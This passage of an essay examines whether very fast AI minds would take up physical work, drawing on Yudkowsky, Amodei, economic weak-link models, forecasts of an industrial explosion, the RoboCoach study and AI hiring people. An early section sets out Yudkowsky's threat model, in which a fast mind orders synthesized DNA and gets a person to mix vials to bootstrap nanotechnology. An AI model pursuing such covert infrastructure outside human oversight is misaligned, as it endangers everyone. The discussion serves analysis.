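The best answer to these limits is to use many bodies. A million millimetre-tall bodies would weigh about 70 grams in total and could pull as hard as one person, so they could do a lot of work with little material on tasks that divide into small pieces, such as assembling tiny devices, but not on tasks like lifting a girder. The mind could run on a computer in the same building and control a body by radio, with a delay of about a subjective millisecond. But engineers can't yet build a body that small with useful hands, eyes and a power supply, so the first fast minds would have to work with larger and slower machines.

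### A week by courier

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a fast mind would first aim for better tools. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) calls this aim "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. In his example, the mind works out how proteins fold and designs some that will assemble themselves into a simple machine. It emails the DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order, and gets somebody to mix the delivered vials. The first machine builds a better one, and so on until the mind has molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom.

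Yudkowsky guesses that a fast mind might take a week to acquire nanotechnology, which is about 19,000 subjective years at a million-fold speed-up. He picks nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are identical, ready-made parts from which a machine could build copies of itself. Once the mind had nanotechnology, physical events could happen at the mind's pace.

The scenario leaves almost no time for mistakes. Exact quantum calculations require impractical amounts of computation for all but the smallest molecules, and the errors in approximate methods can exceed the energy differences that determine how a molecule behaves. A designer who can't trust the calculation has to make the molecule and test it. If each round of synthesis and delivery takes a week and the design needs fifty rounds, the project takes about a year at any k. Ordering thousands of variants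 at once would help, except where the next design depends on the last result.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since achieved one of these steps. It predicts protein structures so well that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but no molecular factory followed within a week. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is not a fast general mind, and predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a new machine. Still, it suggests that protein folding was only one of several missing steps.

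Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins and, through them, even bone. It treats biology as a lower limit on what such machines could do. Because the machines could copy themselves, the tiny amount of material a courier can deliver could be enough to start with. A bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram and doubles every 20 minutes would become a tonne in about 20 hours if it never ran out of food. However, the existence of cells doesn't show how many attempts would fail before the first artificial version worked.

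### Amodei's slower route

Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky about how quickly this could happen, and he rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists the "speed of the outside world" first among the limits on intelligence, followed by missing data, unpredictable systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A large project such as a cure for cancer may therefore take some minimum amount of time, however intelligent the AI is.

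But he doesn't expect the delays to keep AI in software. He describes a virtual biologist that controls laboratory robots, or tells people which experiments to run, and he thinks it could speed up the discovery of major new tools in biology by ten times or more. His evidence is that earlier discoveries could often have been made sooner if someone had thought of them. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

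Amodei adds that intelligence can get around some physical limits in the long run, for instance by finding a test on cells that replaces one on animals. Suppose a project needs twenty mouse experiments in sequence, each lasting three months, for a total of five years. If cell cultures could answer the first nineteen questions in three days each, only the last would still need a three-month mouse experiment, and the project would take about five months.

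An online reply, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that nobody can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is fair, but failing to rule out a shortcut is a poor reason to expect one within a week. Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree about timing, but both expect a capable mind to work on the slow steps, because that is where it could save the most time. This is nearly the opposite of the prediction that it would leave those steps alone.

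### Cooling pipes and permits

Even a mind that wanted only computation would need a lot of heavy industry. Hanson's ems spend most of their time in virtual offices, yet cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume of their cities. The pipes might carry an icy slurry in and nearly boiling water out. He estimates that ems spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. Faster minds need more hardware, so they depend on this infrastructure more than slow ones do.

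Laws and public opposition can delay this kind of construction. Amodei cites nuclear power as a technology that works well but, because of regulation or misplaced fears, has had much less effect than it could. An AI company can't make a regulator or an electorate decide sooner by thinking faster. For a mind at k = 100, the two years between US congressional elections would last two subjective centuries.

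A ban can also just move construction elsewhere. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if one US state bans robots, the factories will go up in a neighbouring one, and if one country bans them, another will collect the profits. Data centres are probably easier to move than factories, since their product travels by cable. Wherever they go, they need electricity and cooling, which gives AI companies a reason to work on power plants and on chips that use less power.

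### One expander in a million

Cannell argued that fast civilisations would turn inward and mostly ignore space. Several commenters replied that most minds' preferences hardly matter, because outward-looking groups would have more resources than inward-looking ones if the two ever competed for them. One commenter thought a single dissenting agent would be enough to make all the others irrelevant.

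The argument depends on compound growth. Suppose one agent in a million expands, doubling its resources every year, while the rest keep what they have. The expanding agent has as much as all the others combined after 20 years and about a thousand times as much after 30. At 3 per cent growth a year, it would take more than 450 years to match them.

The weak assumption is that the other agents don't grow. Agents that make their computers denser and more efficient are also growing in the sense that matters to them, so the result depends on the difference between the two growth rates. They also start with nearly everything, and twenty years is a long time for them to notice the expander and restrain it. The expander also can't keep doubling every year, because no civilisation can expand faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows only as the cube of time.

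Selection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the whole universe beyond Earth would stay empty because fast minds found it dull. It is a much weaker guide to what an ordinary agent would work on, since nearly all of the minds in the example would still be focused on the digital world for most of those first twenty years.

### What happens when software is nearly free

Economics gives a more immediate reason to take physical work, because people pay more for whatever is scarce. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study this with a model of *weak links*, essential tasks that limit total production when any one of them is in short supply. The usual example of a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

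Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine tasks much as Demirer and colleagues combined the stages of software work, with an elasticity of substitution below one. A version with two tasks and an elasticity of one half is easy to work out by hand. Let D be the amount of digital work and P the amount of physical work, with equal weights. Output is then

Y = 1 / (½/D + ½/P)

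Both start at 1, so output is also 1. The table keeps P at 1 and increases only the digital work. The third column shows the extra output per unit from a small increase in physical work, which is what a competitive employer would pay for each unit of that work.

| Digital work, D | Output, Y | Value of one more unit of physical work | Digital work's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
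| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.1% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

A thousandfold increase in digital work only doubles output. It also quadruples the value of physical work and makes a unit of digital work almost worthless.

This changes a blocked mind's choice. At k = 1,000, with ten minutes of human thought per loop, a physical loop with a ten-minute delay had to be worth about 375 times as much as a digital loop with a one-second delay to be the better choice. In this model, a unit of physical work is worth D² times a unit of digital work when P is 1. If each loop produces one unit, physical work becomes the better choice once D reaches about 19. The first fast minds might all go into software, which would make software less attractive to later ones.

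The threshold depends on the elasticity between digital and physical work, which nobody has measured. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5, but for capital and labour. At an elasticity of one, the payoff ratio would be D instead of D², and digital work would have to grow 375-fold before the physical loop caught up.

A computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes this example from Jones and adds that the US economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year throughout. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so with the same elasticity, unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

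That calculation leaves out the main benefit of automation in the model, which comes from machines taking over more tasks. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) in US private business would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines took over each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that the numbers are preliminary. Still, if most gains come from automating more tasks, physical tasks are the obvious place to look for further gains once machines do most of the digital ones.

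Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late. The harm may come earlier, he adds, because someone who breaks a single link can stop the whole chain. His examples are attacks on the financial system or a virology laboratory by someone misusing an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. Digital work could therefore have large physical effects without robots.

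### Doubling times from 28 years to a week

In the example, the physical share of the work stayed fixed at 1. If AI can build and run robots, that share can also grow, which raises the ceiling. Some writers expect this to cause an *industrial explosion*, in which automated factories build more automated factories at an accelerating rate.

Forecasts of how fast the economy could then grow differ enormously.

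| Forecast | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues the historical pattern | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, if the whole economy automates like the computer industry | 13% a year by 2040 | Under 6 years |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Under 3 years |
| Binder, after full automation | Physical output only | About 1 year |
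| Hanson, for an economy of ems | Whole economy | A few weeks |
| Davidson and MacAskill, the fast case they discuss | Physical economy | 1 week |

The 13 per cent comes from Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. In that scenario, growth keeps accelerating until the model gives infinite income in about 2060, which means only that its equations stop being useful by then. The blogger expects faster growth because automation could happen earlier than Jones's scenarios allow. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, sets out the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might impose.

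Binder gives the most detailed calculation. He starts with US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, then replaces workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can also manufacture. He uses a method from John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. He finds that its factories could produce a complete second set of factories in about a year, doubling the economy. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If owners reinvested only half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

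Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and Binder says it has little reason to invest much more, because new factories would have no one to work in them. Robots would change this, but not immediately, because there are few to start with and electricity supply would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run out, and clean energy at present costs would push doubling times closer to two years.

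Binder's answer to Jones and Tonetti is that people can move between tasks. Suppose 100 workers share 20 tasks equally, and machines take over 19 of them. All 100 workers can now do the last task, which used to have five, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This is a good reply if the last task needs more workers and anyone can learn it, but not if the task needs rare talent, a particular piece of land or a regulator's permission. Binder admits that regulation would slow things down but thinks some government would always allow it.

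His calculation doesn't include the speed at which AI thinks. The pace of an industrial explosion depends on how long machines take to make more machines, and a faster mind shortens that time only by finding a better way to make them. He assumes no new technology, whereas the weekly case needs a great deal of it. Davidson and MacAskill's three phases begin with AI directing human workers, continue with machines that reproduce without people, and end with atomically precise manufacturing, which is much like Yudkowsky's nanotechnology. Even a weekly doubling would take nearly two subjective years for an AI at k = 100.

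Running the robots wouldn't require very fast minds either. In the earlier cost calculation, jobs with long delays went to cheap, slow minds. AI could therefore fill factories and building sites while the fastest minds did something else. Binder and Bostrom could both be right, because Binder is predicting what AI in general would do and Bostrom what the fastest minds would prefer.

### Digital agents that train robots

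A fast mind can also influence physical work without waiting for each movement. In *From Digital to Physical*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents could do part of a robotics researcher's job. Their system, RoboCoach, receives a written task description, a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker. It writes and edits the code that trains a policy, and only the policy controls the robot directly.

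After each attempt, the agent gets error messages that show whether the code runs and training curves that show whether the policy is learning. A second model watches video of the robot and tells the agent what went wrong, such as a jerky approach that knocks an object aside. RoboCoach stores every attempt in a branching record, so it can continue from the latest version, go back to an earlier one or start again.

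Lei and colleagues tested RoboCoach on 32 tasks in four simulators and ran each finished policy 100 times. Across seven language models, the policies succeeded 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for policies from the code that human experts had written for the simulators. The best model reached 80 per cent with RoboCoach's feedback but only 40 per cent when it had to write the code in one go. In a comparison on four tasks, removing the error messages cut success from 61 to 50 per cent, a larger drop than removing the video caused.

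On four tasks with real robots in two laboratories, average success rose from 51 per cent with the experts' code to 68 per cent with RoboCoach's. This is encouraging because a policy that works in simulation can fail on hardware, but four tasks are very few. The experts' code was a strong standard because people had typically refined it through repeated use, though Lei and colleagues don't treat it as the best that people could do. In 21 of the 32 simulated tasks, the agent started with working code that the researchers call sub-optimal, so beating the experts there seems to have meant improving code they had supplied. Someone also had to define every task and how to score it, which is much of the difficulty in a real home or factory.

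Work like this only partly fits the prediction. The agent spends its time on code, as Bostrom and Karpathy would expect, but the result is a robot that can put a banana on a plate. The work also makes economic sense, because a developer can copy a finished policy to a thousand robots, and the policy can react in a fraction of a second while the model that trained it works on something else. But every new policy still has to be trained and eventually tested on hardware, and a faster agent can't speed up the hardware tests.

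### Hiring people

The other indirect method is to direct people, who already have good hands, so no robots are needed. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes ordering materials and giving directions to humans, and Yudkowsky's scenario depends on somebody to mix the vials. Davidson and MacAskill describe an industrial explosion whose first phase is human labour directed by AI. Binder thinks that more people might work in factories during the early boom.

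Small examples already exist. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a shop in its office, and people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves for it. Claude had more trouble with pricing than with the physical work. It gave discounts too easily and sold some goods at a loss. In August 2026, Binder still compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child with a lemonade stand.

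To a mind running at k = 1,000, an errand that takes a person an hour lasts nearly six subjective weeks. But if each instruction needs the amount of thought a human could do in ten minutes, the mind could keep about 6,000 people busy on such errands by switching between them, and it would hardly ever have to wait. Checking their work could be harder than directing it, because the mind would see only what workers, cameras and sensors reported, and some workers would make mistakes or lie.

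Hiring people may also be temporary. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that could replace a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of round-the-clock work. Anyone whose agents had begun by hiring people would then have a strong reason to buy robots instead.
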